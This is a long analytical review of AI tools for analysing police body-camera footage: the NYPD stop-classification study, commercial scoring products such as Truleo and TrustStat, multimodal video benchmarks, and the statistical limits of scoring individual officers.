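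In the NYPD Monitor's 2024 audit, about 41% of confirmed stops had no report. The share fell to 27% by the second quarter of 2025, and the Monitor's *Thirty-Second Report* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, still tracks the problem. Officers made about 4.7 million recordings of investigative encounters in 2023, but the Monitor's team reviews only about 575 encounters a quarter. A program that could pick out likely stops would be useful even if it made many mistakes.

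### Judges as annotators

Twelve retired judges reviewed street encounters from two months in spring 2022. Two judges considered each encounter, and a third joined if they disagreed about its level or its lawfulness. Two judges had to agree on each label. The judges found undocumented stops in 19 of the 622 encounters that officers had treated as low-level (Level 1 or 2), or about 3%. In a second group of encounters, which officers had reported or labelled as stops, 23% of the people stopped had no stop report.

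These reference labels are unusually good because the annotators had spent years deciding the same kind of question in court. They still disagreed often enough that a third judge had to review 8% of the contacts with individuals in the low-level sample and 25% in the stop sample. Even then, the judges could not agree on the lawfulness of 7% of stops. A classifier has to learn from these borderline decisions too, so some of its apparent errors will be cases on which judges disagree.

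The judges also had information that a transcript lacks, because they watched the video and could read police reports and radio logs. An officer who stops a man matching a robbery suspect's description may use the same words as an officer acting on a hunch. CUNY ISLG excluded 26 people from its analysis of lawfulness because their stop reports turned up only after the judges had decided, and the reports might have changed those decisions.

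The other labels came from the Monitor's team. Two of its experts reviewed 400 recordings a year that officers had labelled Level 2, and decided whether each one showed a stop. The Stanford University team used three samples in all:

| Sample | Usable encounters | Source of the labels | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' sample, spring 2022 | 1,702 | Retired judges and officers' own records | Classifying stops |
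| Monitor's sample, 2022–2024 | 1,156 | Two experts on the Monitor's team | Finding undocumented stops |
| Consent searches, 2023 | 1,770 | Officers' stop reports | Studying requests to search |

The judges had assessed each person separately. The researchers could not reliably tell from a transcript whom an officer was addressing, so they treated a whole encounter as a stop if officers had stopped anyone in it. They used one recording per encounter for the classifiers.

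### Four classification tasks

The researchers tested the classifiers on four tasks, using five-fold cross-validation. In each task, they discarded examples from the larger category until the two were the same size, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Best word-based model | Best fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documented stops from low-level encounters | 91.0% | 88.9% |
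| Find undocumented stops among Level 2 recordings | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Separate all stops from all low-level encounters | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| Separate unlawful stops from lawful ones | 71.6% | 70.2% |

The word-based models use a list of the 5,000 most common words and phrases of up to three words. They count each item in a transcript and give less weight to items that appear in nearly every transcript. A linear support vector machine, the best model on three of the four tasks, then finds the weights that best separate stops from other encounters. The model labels a transcript a stop if its weighted total is above a threshold.

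The 91.0% figure comes from the easiest task. The researchers had removed the stops that officers failed to document properly, which are probably the least clear-cut. The remaining stops and the low-level encounters may differ in subject as much as in restraint. Low-level encounters include conversations with victims and witnesses, whereas officers gave suspected weapon possession as the basis for 46% of the stops they reported in that period. "Knife", "gun" and "pocket" were among the words that most strongly predicted a stop. "Business card" was another strong predictor, but officers must offer their cards to people they stop, so the phrase partly reflects that the officer already regarded the encounter as a stop.

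Accuracy drops to 72.9% for finding undocumented stops, a task closer to the practical problem. The balanced data contained only 216 stops and 216 other encounters, so sampling error alone is about four points either way. The experts may also have relied on details missing from the transcripts, such as several officers surrounding a person so he could not walk away.

A classifier could do well on the third task just by recognizing which sample a transcript came from. About 75% of encounters in the judges' sample were stops, compared with 19% in the Monitor's sample, so labelling everything from the first sample a stop and everything from the second low-level would be right about 78% of the time. The classifier's input didn't specify the sample, but the transcripts may have contained clues. Human transcribers had corrected some transcripts in the judges' sample only, and their notes for unintelligible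 speech could identify those transcripts. Training on one sample and testing on the other would show how much of the 81.8% depends on such clues.

Word-based models did slightly better than the two fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and ModernBERT. Both language models are small by current standards, and the researchers had few examples to train them on. DistilBERT can take in only about 512 word pieces, and many encounters are longer. ModernBERT handles longer texts and came within a point of the best word-based model on two tasks. The researchers kept all the data on their own encrypted computers and did not test a large general-purpose model, so their comparison does not show how well current large models could do.

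On the last task, some predictors of an unlawful stop, including "explain to you" and "the reason for", look like good practice. In Rho and colleagues' study of opening words, officers who gave a reason at the start were less likely to search the driver. In New York, officers may have explained themselves after someone objected, since "for no reason" and "nothing on me" were also strong predictors. These weights can help a reviewer decide which footage to watch, but a department that used them as advice would discourage its officers from explaining stops.

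### What transcript errors cost

Axon, which runs the website where the NYPD stores its footage, supplied the automatic transcripts. The researchers checked them against 341 transcripts that professional transcribers had corrected. The average word error rate was 0.31, between the low rate Field and colleagues found for officers in traffic stops and the much higher rate they found for drivers. The New York study says in one place that the error rate is higher for officers' speech, but then concludes that results about officers are more dependable. Field and colleagues' figures contradict the first claim but agree with the second.

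Speaker labels were much worse. The diarization error rate adds up three kinds of mistake, measured in seconds:

diarization error rate = (missed speech + non-speech marked as speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech

The three parts of the error rate averaged 0.172, 0.281 and 0.254, for a total of about 0.706. The total can exceed 1 because the second part counts time when nobody was speaking, so 0.706 doesn't mean that 71% of lines had the wrong speaker. The transcripts had the right speaker for about 57% of speaking time. The researchers call this level of performance "largely unusable".

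The researchers had hoped to correct most of the transcripts by hand. But they could not agree with the police on terms for releasing the audio, so the transcribers had to work inside Axon's website instead of their usual software. Many found this so difficult that they left the project.

To estimate what the errors cost, the researchers compared the third classifier's accuracy on the two kinds of transcript. It was right for 87.6% of the human-corrected transcripts and 81.2% of the automatic ones. They conclude that better transcription is a very promising way to improve the models. It may be, but all 341 corrected transcripts came from the judges' sample, which is easier to classify, while the automatic ones include all 1,156 recordings from the Monitor's sample. Suppose transcript quality made no difference at all, and the classifier was 87.6% accurate throughout the judges' sample and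 73.7% accurate on the Monitor's. Its accuracy on the automatic transcripts would then be:

(1,361 × 87.6% + 1,156 × 73.7%) / 2,517 = 81.2%

That is exactly the published figure. An accuracy of 73.7% is also plausible for the Monitor's sample, where the classifier built for undocumented stops reached 72.9%. The difference between the samples could therefore explain the entire gap. A fair test would be to run the classifier on both versions of the same 341 transcripts.

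### Asking for consent to search

Police can search someone without a warrant or probable cause if the person freely consents. New York City law requires officers to explain that the person may refuse and to confirm that the person understands. The NYPD's Patrol Guide suggests wording that includes "I can only search you, if you consent" and "Do you understand?", though officers may use other words.

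The researchers looked for this language in 3,695 recordings of 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had reported asking for consent. "Consent" appeared in 12.7% of the stops and "search" in 46.0%. Both words and the phrase "you understand" appeared in only 3.2%.

These counts are fairly reliable despite the poor transcripts, because the recognizer has to catch the word only once, in any of the recordings. Attributing it to the wrong speaker or getting the surrounding words wrong doesn't affect the count. The researchers could also estimate how often the recognizer missed the word. Of the 93 human-corrected transcripts that contained "search", 80 also had it in their automatic versions. Adjusting for that miss rate raises the share of stops with "search" from 46% to about 53%.

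The same correction for "consent" is much less certain, because the word occurred in only six corrected transcripts. The automatic versions caught it in four of them, and correcting for that rate would raise the share of searches that included the word from 12.7% to about 19%. The researchers conclude that at least 75% of the searches probably did not include the word, and they describe their assumptions as extremely conservative. But they treat four out of six as the true detection rate. If the recognizer catches the word only a third of the time, the word occurred in about 38% of the searches, which is still a minority.

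Claims about who said "consent" are far weaker. The researchers trained a second program to recognize officers' speech and tuned it to avoid crediting officers with civilians' words. When they checked it on automatic transcripts, 91.3% of the speech it attributed to officers did come from officers, but it found only 60.9% of what officers had said. The program attributed the word to civilians in 8.4% of stops and to officers in 7.4%, and the researchers report that civilians used it more often. But when they read 50 examples themselves, they found that officers had said it in 38. The program had missed many of the officers' lines, which made civilians appear to use the word more than officers did.

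In the 50 examples of "consent", officers used the word to ask for permission in 14 cases and to confirm it in ten. In most of the others, officers were talking to each other or civilians were refusing. Only ten of the 50 examples of "search" were requests or confirmations. If those proportions hold generally, officers used "consent" to ask for or confirm permission in about 6% of the stops, and "search" in about 9%. Both estimates are rough because the researchers read only the first mention in each transcript.

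Officers often used softer wording. Requests like "can I check" appeared in 36.7% of the stops, and "do you mind" in 16.8%. A "check" sounds quicker and less intrusive than a search. "Do you mind?" is ambiguous, because both "yes" and "no" can mean a refusal. One person answered, "No, I don't want you to take a look", while others refused by saying that they did mind. An officer who hears only the "no" may take it as permission.

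In about 48 stops, the transcript contained "don't consent", "not consent" or "no consent", almost always spoken by a civilian. In about half of those stops, officers recorded that the person had consented. Some of those people may have changed their minds later in the stop, but there are few enough recordings for someone to watch them all.

These counts show that officers rarely ask for consent in the clear form their guide suggests, but they don't measure how many searches were unlawful. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how many officers were present and whether they blocked the person's way, and someone can consent freely without hearing the word "consent".

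The evidence of racial differences is weaker. A comparison of Black, Hispanic and other civilians found no significant difference in how often "mind" requests occurred. The researchers then compared Black civilians with everyone else and found rates of 20.6% and 15.3%. These can't be simple percentages from the same data as the overall 16.8%, because two-thirds of the civilians were Black, which would make the overall figure about 19%. They may be adjusted estimates. Commands were also more frequent in searches of Black and Hispanic civilians, by 0.28 and 0.21 per 100 words. But the program counted any utterance that began with a verb such as "wait" or "stop", so it could have counted a civilian's protest as a command.

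### The racial gap in "stop-like" language

The classifiers also give each encounter a probability of being a stop. The researchers used this probability to measure how "stop-like" the language was, and compared it across groups within the low-level encounters. The table shows how many percentage points higher it was for each group than for white and other-race civilians, after adjusting for factors such as borough, gender and local crime.

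| Classifier | Hispanic civilians | Black civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Documented stops | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Undocumented stops | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| All stops | 9.0 | 10.3 |

Including the unadjusted figures, the gap is about 5 to 11 percentage points. A nine-point gap would mean, for example, an average probability of 20% for white civilians and 29% for Black civilians. The experts had classified these encounters as below the level of a stop, so the gap is not a count of hidden stops. Officers may have been more forceful with Black and Hispanic civilians while staying within the legal limit. But the difference could also come from what civilians said, because the classifiers used everyone's words.

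*Use AI to analyze bodyworn camera footage*, the researchers' opinion article in Vital City, attributes the gap to "the language officers use". Stanford Law School's *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* attributes it partly to officers using more profanity and casual language with Black and Hispanic civilians. The study filed with the court does not compare profanity between groups. One phrase that predicted an undocumented stop was "what the fuck", which the researchers think civilians probably said.

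Civilians probably said several of the other predictive phrases too, including "nothing on me", "ain't got nothing" and "don't got nothing". "Ain't" and double negatives are common in African American English, though many other New Yorkers use them. Suppose an officer politely asks two people whether they are carrying anything sharp. One says "I ain't got nothing on me" and the other says "I don't have anything". The first transcript may get a higher score even though the officer treated both people the same way.

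The researchers recognized part of this problem. About 57% of the encounters with Black civilians in their data were stops, compared with 30% of those with white and other-race civilians, so a classifier could learn to treat any expression typical of Black speakers as a sign of a stop. To prevent this, they trained a new model only on encounters with Black civilians and used it to score everyone. This model gives no weight to an expression that Black New Yorkers use equally often in stops and casual encounters, even if white New Yorkers rarely use it.

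The gap remained, at 6.8 points for Black civilians and 6.9 for Hispanic civilians, so different rates of stops in the training data cannot explain all of it. Dialect could still contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black civilians say "ain't got nothing" in 20% of stops and 5% of low-level encounters, because officers ask about weapons more often during stops. The phrase is then a real sign of a stop among Black civilians, and the new model will give it a positive weight. White civilians who are asked the same question in low-level encounters say "I don't have anything" and get a lower score than Black civilians who use the phrase.

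The researchers could test this by replacing dialect forms with standard equivalents and scoring the transcripts again. They could also score only the officers' words in the 341 corrected transcripts, where the speaker labels are reliable. Finally, they could check calibration within each group, since the published calibration curves combine everyone. If 30% of Black civilians' encounters with a score of 0.3 are stops but 40% of white civilians' are, the same score corresponds to a different probability of a stop for each group.

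Group size may also contribute to the gap in the judges' sample. The researchers coded an encounter as Black if it involved any Black civilian, so larger groups were more likely to fall into that category. Officers dealt with about 2.8 people per encounter in the judges' stop sample and 1.9 in the low-level sample, so larger groups may also sound more like stops. The adjustments did not include group size. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared in the Monitor's sample, where reviewers recorded the race of the main person involved.

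The largest racial gaps came from the classifier for unlawful stops. In undocumented stops, its estimated probability of unlawful conduct was 22 points higher for Black civilians and 17 points higher for Hispanic civilians, after adjustment. With a model trained only on Black civilians, the gaps were 15 and 12.5 points. These are gaps in the estimates of a classifier that was 71.6% accurate, though Vital City presents them as gaps in how officers behaved. CUNY ISLG had the judges' verdicts and reached no firm conclusion about race, because officers had stopped too few people who were neither Black nor Hispanic. After weighting to make the groups comparable, the effective sample size for those people was only about 50, and the classifier's scores can't replace the missing verdicts.

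### Ranking recordings for an audit

Using the scores to choose footage for review is easier to justify, because a person still decides whether each recording shows a stop. The researchers simulated this with the Monitor's 1,156 Level 2 recordings, of which 216 (18.7%) showed undocumented stops. They ranked the recordings by score, and each score came from a model that had not been trained on that recording.

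| Recordings reviewed | Stops found | Hit rate | Share of all 216 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 highest-ranked | 109 | 36.3% | 50% |
| 300 at random (expected) | 56 | 18.7% | 26% |
| 856 lower-ranked | 107 | 12.5% | 50% |

Ranking nearly doubles the number of stops that reviewers find in the same time. The project page, *AI for Research*, describes this as finding half the stops with a quarter of the effort, and the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026) makes a similar claim. The quarter figure is correct compared with reviewing every recording. But reviewers choosing at random would need only about 580 recordings to find 109 stops, so ranking saves about half the effort of random selection.

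Even that improvement would help. Of 1,178 reported stops in the judges' sample, NYPD supervisors found that officers lacked reasonable suspicion in 11, while the judges found 117 such stops. But supervisors who miss nine in ten of these problems may need better training or stronger incentives more than a better list of videos, because they can still approve a bad stop after a ranking sends them the recording.

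The hit rate would probably be lower across the city. The simulation used only Level 2 recordings, but in the judges' low-level sample, which was mostly Level 1, only about 3% of encounters included an undocumented stop. As with forecasts of escalation, precision falls when the event is rarer. If the model ranked these encounters as well as it ranked the Monitor's, about 7% of those in its top quarter would include an undocumented stop, still more than twice the rate from random selection.

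The study's projection for the whole city is much more optimistic. The very highest-ranked recordings in the test were all stops, and the researchers estimate that about the top 3% could have a hit rate near 100%. The NYPD made about 183,000 low-level recordings a month in 2025, so the top 3% would be 5,490 a month. The researchers conclude that reviewing these would turn up recordings "with a very high likelihood of being unreported stops".

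The 3% was calculated from the wrong total. The unbroken run at the top of the ranking contained seven recordings, which is about 3% of the 216 undocumented stops but only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings. Applying 0.6% to 183,000 recordings gives about 1,100 a month, a fifth of the published figure.

Seven correct results in a row are also weak evidence for a hit rate near 100%, because a true rate of 65% would still produce them about one time in 20. If only about 3% of low-level encounters include an undocumented stop, a top 3% made up entirely of such stops would contain nearly all of them in the city. In the test, the top 26% of recordings ranked by the model contained only half of them.

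In Vital City, the researchers use a smaller fraction and write that the top 1% would probably reveal "thousands of undocumented stops per month". One percent of 183,000 recordings is 1,830, so the top 1% could not reveal thousands of stops even if each recording showed a different one. Several officers often record the same encounter, which lowers the number further. In the judges' study, about 656,000 low-level recordings came from roughly 200,000 encounters.

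The researchers rightly recommend keeping random audits alongside the ranked ones. A ranked sample over-represents stops by design, so it can't show how common undocumented stops are or whether the problem is improving. It could also distort racial comparisons. The study found a cluster of stops of white and other-race civilians in which the language resembled that of low-level encounters. Reviewers who start at the top of the list would tend to miss those stops, making undocumented stops look even more concentrated among Black civilians than they are.

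Mylan Denerstein, the current Monitor, told the court that the models could help screen footage for human review, a more modest claim than the citywide projection. *Underreporting of Terry Stops by the NYPD* (Denerstein, 2024) lists Eberhardt as a member of the Monitor's team, so Denerstein isn't an outside judge of the work. Voigt had also written the program that grouped recordings into encounters for the City University researchers, and Camp had advised them on sampling.

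A small trial would be more informative than another projection. The Monitor could take one month of low-level recordings, select the 300 with the highest scores and another 300 at random, and mix them. The reviewers should not know which are which, because someone who knows that a program has flagged a recording may be more likely to see a stop in it.

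## Commercial and video-based review of police footage

In the New York study, the classifiers would only flag recordings for a person to watch. Several companies sell police departments software that also rates individual officers, the best known being Truleo. By the company's count, 30 police agencies used it in 2024, including the New York Police Department, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). The police in Alameda, California, paid $36,000 a year for it, and larger departments paid more.

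### What Truleo counts

Truleo transcribes the audio of each recording and looks for language that it treats as professional or unprofessional. According to a Denver Post report, *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024), profanity, insults and threats count against an officer, while a rating of highly professional requires the officer to use appropriate language and explain actions, such as frisking someone or issuing a citation, before taking them. The software ignores tone of voice and physical force, so an officer who politely explains a frisk and then shoves the man against a wall could get the top rating.

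A company press release, ABN Newswire's *Recognizing Police Professionalism* (2024), claims that Truleo "analyzes 100 percent of BWC video" (footage from body-worn cameras). More accurately, Truleo analyzes the words in all the recordings. Words can mislead without context. R Street Institute's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* gives the example of friendly swearing, which software could label as hostile, and recommends that a person review every report.

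Alameda's police chief, Nishant Joshi, calls Truleo's software an early warning system for good behavior as well as bad. WBHM, which carried the same story as NHPR, describes him looking up a traffic stop that the software had rated as highly professional, partly because the officer had quickly explained the stop. A supervisor can check whether the officer did so by playing the first minute of the recording, but the overall rating is harder to check because it depends on how much weight the company gives each behavior.

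Truleo also scores the people officers talk to. *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body Worn Camera Review Technology*, Arnold Ventures' plan for a trial in Arizona, lists these measures as gratitude, risk and noncompliance. They are probably less reliable than the measures for officers, because speech recognizers make many more mistakes with drivers' words than with officers'.

### Whether feedback changes officers' behavior

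The police in Aurora, Colorado, signed a one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo under an interim chief, Art Acevedo, who had advised the company. He said he had given up his investment in it before joining the department. After he left in January 2024, the city let the contract end. A city spokesman told the Denver Post there had been concerns about how well the software worked, including inaccurate transcripts.

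While the contract ran, researchers from the University of South Carolina and Clemson University tested the software's effect on 220 Aurora officers. One group received no feedback, another could look up its own scores, and a third heard about its scores from supervisors. Over six months, incidents of unprofessional language fell by 48% among officers who checked their own scores and by 67% among those who heard from supervisors, compared with the same officers' earlier rates. The early summary that the Denver Post obtained did not report the change in the group without feedback, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Much of it could well have happened anyway, because Aurora was under court-ordered reform at the time.

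The same team ran a second trial with 180 officers at the Richland County Sheriff's Department in South Carolina. According to a company press release that Stirm Group reposted, professional behavior increased by 82%. That could be a rise from 5% of encounters to 9%, or from 40% to 73%. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, called the early summary "absolutely conclusive proof", while the lead researcher, Ian Adams, told the same newspaper that the results were preliminary.

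Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026) are more cautious than Tassone in their published article, *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, and describe the findings of the two randomized trials as "mixed but positive". Substandard conduct fell significantly in the department under court-ordered reform, and highly professional conduct increased in the other. They attribute the difference to the departments' circumstances. This is plausible, since a well-run department may have few insults left to eliminate, but two departments are too few to test it.

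The Arizona trial also looked at outcomes that Truleo does not score. Its researchers randomly assigned officers in Apache Junction and Casa Grande to use Truleo or not for six months. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers with Truleo received more ratings of high professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses of the two departments together, but those results did not reliably remain significant after corrections for multiple comparisons. The corrections matter because the researchers compared at least six outcomes, and even if the software had no effect, six independent outcomes would give about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one significant result.

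The reduction in force, if real, would be better evidence of changed conduct than a higher Truleo score, because officers who see their scores can learn which phrases count, as officers in Oakland might after their training course. The trials also don't measure how often Truleo's labels are correct. Mustafa and Husain cite earlier research on software that two American departments routinely used to analyze body-camera audio, although nobody had assessed its accuracy.

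### Validating a secret score

TrustStat, a competing product from Polis Solutions, has more public validation evidence. It analyzes video as well as speech and can detect facial expressions and body movements, according to the Policing Project. The federally funded study *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compared TrustStat's ratings with those of 66 people: 30 community members, 23 academics and graduate students, and 13 police supervisors. Each person was to watch ten Dallas recordings and rate how fairly and respectfully the officer acted. The National Policing Institute, a research organization, ran the evaluation, but four of the report's ten authors are from Polis, including its chief executive.

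The researchers found no statistically significant difference between TrustStat's scores and those of any human group. The software's median score was 89.5, compared with 90.5 to 93.0 for the human groups. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers stretched TrustStat's original scores, which ran from −0.02 to 0.26, to cover the same range as the human scores before comparing them. A test with only ten videos can also easily miss a real difference.

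A more basic problem is that the test compared the overall level of the scores and did not check whether people and software gave high scores to the same videos. Suppose people score three videos 70, 90 and 110, and a program scores them 110, 90 and 70. The medians are identical, so the test finds no difference, even though the program ranked the videos in reverse order. The researchers' chart of average scores is more informative, and shows that people and software gave similar scores to most of the ten videos.

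The exceptions were two recordings of people in distress who said little or nothing to the officers. TrustStat gave both much higher scores than human raters did for participation, which is meant to measure whether the officer let the person have a say. It gave one recording 17.2, while the human groups averaged 11.3 to 11.5. The human scale had three questions worth up to seven points each, so the human ratings were slightly below neutral and TrustStat's was clearly positive.

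Those recordings were also easier to analyze than ordinary police footage, because the researchers left out traffic stops, use of force, noisy places, poor lighting and people with heavy accents. A department that bought TrustStat would presumably want to use it on all of these.

A test in Virginia Beach used hundreds of clips from a randomized trial, which had shown that officers who took Polis's de-escalation course repeated fewer commands and started more personal conversations. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared TrustStat's scores for this footage with observations by the researchers' coders. Officers who repeated commands got lower respect scores (a correlation of −0.38), and those whom coders rated as more empathetic got higher ones (0.22). TrustStat therefore measures something relevant, but a correlation of 0.38 means that the two measures share only about 14% of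 their variation, so many individual officers would rank quite differently on them. The software's "clarity" score increased when officers gave more commands and decreased when they showed empathy, so a supervisor who rewarded clarity might be rewarding officers for being bossy.

TrustStat also gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calmness and tone. The researchers conclude that these scores support their original finding that the course worked. But Polis makes both the course and the software. If the course teaches what the company regards as good communication and the software measures the same things, the scores will improve whether or not the public would notice any change. The researchers asked Polis to explain how it calculates the scores, but the company declined, citing trade secrets.

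Outsiders could still validate a secret program by running it on recordings that people have already rated, but they would need access to the program and to footage, and police departments usually control the footage. A civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, argues that the recordings are "civic data" that belong to the public and should be available for research and oversight. The evaluation, written mostly by people who work with the Policing Project, says the technology could help hold police accountable. But it calls for independent tests of the claimed benefits and for elected bodies, rather than the police, to authorize the technology's use.

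### Models that watch the video

Software that reads only transcripts cannot tell whether an officer drew a gun, but newer models can also take in images. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these models recognize what happens in police footage. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 33 students labelled clips from 185 hours of public recordings from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. They noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers then had 12 models classify clips and answer multiple-choice questions about them.

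The most accurate models identified what was happening in about 77% of one-minute clips, and the least accurate in 11%. The figure in Princeton's announcement, that models miss basic details in one case in four, describes the best models, not the typical one. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues add that even Gemini 2.5 Pro had difficulty recognizing a drawn weapon. The models Princeton names, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not measure what the best models of late 2026 can do. The researchers did not test any commercial police products.

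Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would be too low for real use, and his co-author said people would stop trusting the system. Drawn guns are rare, so at that accuracy most alarms would probably be false, as with forecasts of escalation.

Mustafa and Husain tested three models released in 2026, along with a system of their own, on their 27 British recordings. Each system listed events from a set of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times. A detected event counted as correct if it had the right label and overlapped enough in time with the same event in the human-checked list:

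overlap = time covered by both intervals / time covered by either interval

The overlap had to be at least 0.3. If an officer handcuffs someone from 10:00 to 10:20 and the model reports it from 10:10 to 10:30, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33, so the event counts as correct.

| System | Event F1, all recordings | Event F1, mostly shouting or crowd noise | Reported events not supported by the footage |
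|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 63.1 | 49.7 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 44.9 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 38.2 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 37.8 | 29.5% |

Mustafa and Husain also counted partly supported, uncertain and duplicate events as unsupported, so not every event in the last column was invented. Of the 25 unsupported events in their human-checked sample, 15 had no support, five had partial support and five were uncertain. A system can also improve its figure by reporting fewer events, so the F1 scores are needed to check whether it is missing real ones. Every system did worse on recordings that were mainly shouting or crowd noise, though there were only three. A department would most want an accurate account of these encounters.

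Having a model process footage twice can reduce omissions. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a project by Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the camera maker Axon, has a model summarize a one-minute clip, generates questions about the summary, and then has the model process the clip again to answer them. In one example, the first summary described an officer chasing a man, using a Taser and struggling with him. After a follow-up question, the final account added that other officers were there, which could matter to a court deciding whether the man felt free to leave. But another question was how long the struggle lasted, which assumes that there was one. If the first summary is wrong, such questions can reinforce the mistake.

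### A system built with the Rochester police

*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed with the police in Rochester, New York. It runs on the department's own computers because the footage contains personal information and often isn't allowed to leave police control. The system divides each recording into 30-second windows, and a language model that can process images and sound describes each window and places it in one of three categories. "Boring" covers routine patrol. "Could be interesting" covers moderate activity, including minor incidents and successful de-escalation. "Must absolutely watch" covers serious force, drawn weapons, arrests, misconduct and medical emergencies. This last category is based on how important a window is to watch, so it can include an officer saving someone's life as well as misconduct.

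Keita and colleagues ran the system on a random sample from more than 90,000 recordings, with each year represented in proportion to its number of recordings. The 993 usable recordings produced 17,096 windows, of which the model labeled 67.4% boring and 3.5% essential viewing. That leaves reviewers with about five hours of essential footage out of roughly 120. How useful this reduction is depends on how often the model labels a serious event boring, since nobody is likely to review those windows.

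Officers can also ask questions about the footage in ordinary language. Before the system cites a window in its answer, the model must process that window again along with the question. The model can still misread the same images twice, so this step does not rule out unsupported citations, although Keita and colleagues write that it does. The system also keeps a tamper-evident log of the model's output and of every correction, which protects descriptions from secret changes whether or not they are correct.

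The researchers offer OmniEye's source code only to verified police and public-safety agencies. Some of the researchers had worked on an earlier, open-source Rochester system, described in *Towards AI-Driven Policing*. A defence lawyer would have more trouble finding out how OmniEye had described a client's arrest.

### How a wrong event changes a judgment of escalation

An officer who shouts "Drop it! Drop it now!" is responding to a threat if the man in front of him is holding a knife, but may be escalating if the man is holding a phone. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a model has to identify the object from the video. BodyCam-VQA and OmniEye both sample one image per second, and the man's hand may be blurred in all but one of those images, or in all of them.

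The order of events also matters. If a driver pushes an officer and the officer then grabs him, most people would judge the officer differently than if the officer had grabbed him first. Under Mustafa and Husain's rule, a model can be ten seconds off and still get credit for the event. That error is harmless for finding the right part of a recording, but it can change who appears to have started a fight.

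Errors about visible events can also distort research, because studies often define escalation by handcuffing and searching. Rho and colleagues found that officers opened with an order in 22% of escalated stops and 8% of the others. Consider a hypothetical sample of 1,000 stops, of which 140 really escalated. A model that mislabeled 23% of the escalated stops and 23% of the others would label about 306 stops as escalated, 198 of them wrongly. Officers would have opened with an order in about 13% of the stops labeled as escalated and 9% of the others, so most of the difference would disappear. If the model were more likely to report handcuffs when an officer was shouting, the error could instead exaggerate the difference.

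### A score for one officer

A researcher who averages thousands of stops can tolerate many random mistakes. A supervisor who sees a score for one officer can't, because there are far fewer stops to average. Some errors also affect the same officer repeatedly. An officer who speaks quietly, wears the microphone under a jacket or patrols a street of noisy bars may get a poor transcript on every shift. If b is the typical size of this persistent error, e the typical random error for a single stop, and n the number of stops, then:

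typical error in an officer's average = √(b² + e²/n)

With invented values of 0.3 points for b and 0.8 for e, an officer's average over 100 stops would typically be off by 0.31 points. Scoring another thousand stops would barely help, because the persistent error would remain. The average for 200 such officers would be off by only about 0.02 points, since errors from one officer's quiet voice would offset those from another's loud one. If officers' true averages typically differed by 0.3 points, about half of the variation in their scores would be error, so a supervisor who used this software to find the ten worst officers would often choose the wrong people. A study could still use it to measure a department's progress, provided that the errors did not change over time or differ between the groups it compared.

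Even rare mistakes add up for an individual officer. The Aurora trial covered 124,443 videos, or about 566 for each of the 220 officers. If software wrongly flagged 1% of them, the average officer would get five or six false flags in six months. A supervisor could dismiss these by playing each recording, but may see a pattern of misconduct if they look only at the total.

The accuracy a score needs depends on how the supervisor uses it. Truleo lets supervisors clip a good interaction and send the officer a compliment, and an undeserved compliment does little harm. Undeserved discipline or a promotion lost to a wrong score is much more serious. Mustafa and Husain recommend that people check every output that enters a record, and that no disciplinary finding rest on such output without independent human and legal review. A reviewer who checked only the reported events would miss any that the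 system failed to report, such as a driver's threat that explains an officer's harsh reply, so the reviewer would also have to watch the surrounding footage.

A department could test whether its scores are good enough for this purpose by randomly splitting each officer's recordings into two halves and scoring each half separately. If officers rank very differently in the two halves, the scores are mostly noise. A stable ranking would not prove that the scores are accurate, since an officer's quiet voice would lower the scores in both halves equally. To check accuracy, people who have not seen the scores would also need to rate a random sample of each officer's stops, including some with shouting and force.

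## Economics seminars and medical visits

Audiences at economics seminars interrupt the speaker every two to four minutes on average. When the speaker is a job candidate, the seminar also helps the department decide whom to hire. Economists have studied whether audiences treat female speakers differently, first with people taking notes in the room and later with programs that score recordings. Both methods measure interruptions and tone, so researchers can compare them.

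### Coding seminars by hand

For *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (2022), Dupas, Modestino and colleagues recruited 77 coders, mainly graduate students, who took structured notes on 460 talks at 32 universities in early 2019. The presenters were 113 women and 223 men. For each question, the coders noted its start and end, the questioner's gender and seniority, and whether the presenter answered. They also recorded its type, such as a clarification or a criticism, and could mark its tone as supportive, patronizing, disruptive, demeaning or hostile.

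The team considered recording the talks, but many states require permission from everyone whose comments are recorded. Asking for permission might have changed how people behaved, and the first few department chairs the team approached saw only risks for their departments. Coders who would normally attend a seminar could take notes without anyone's consent, so the sample includes audience members who might have refused to be recorded.

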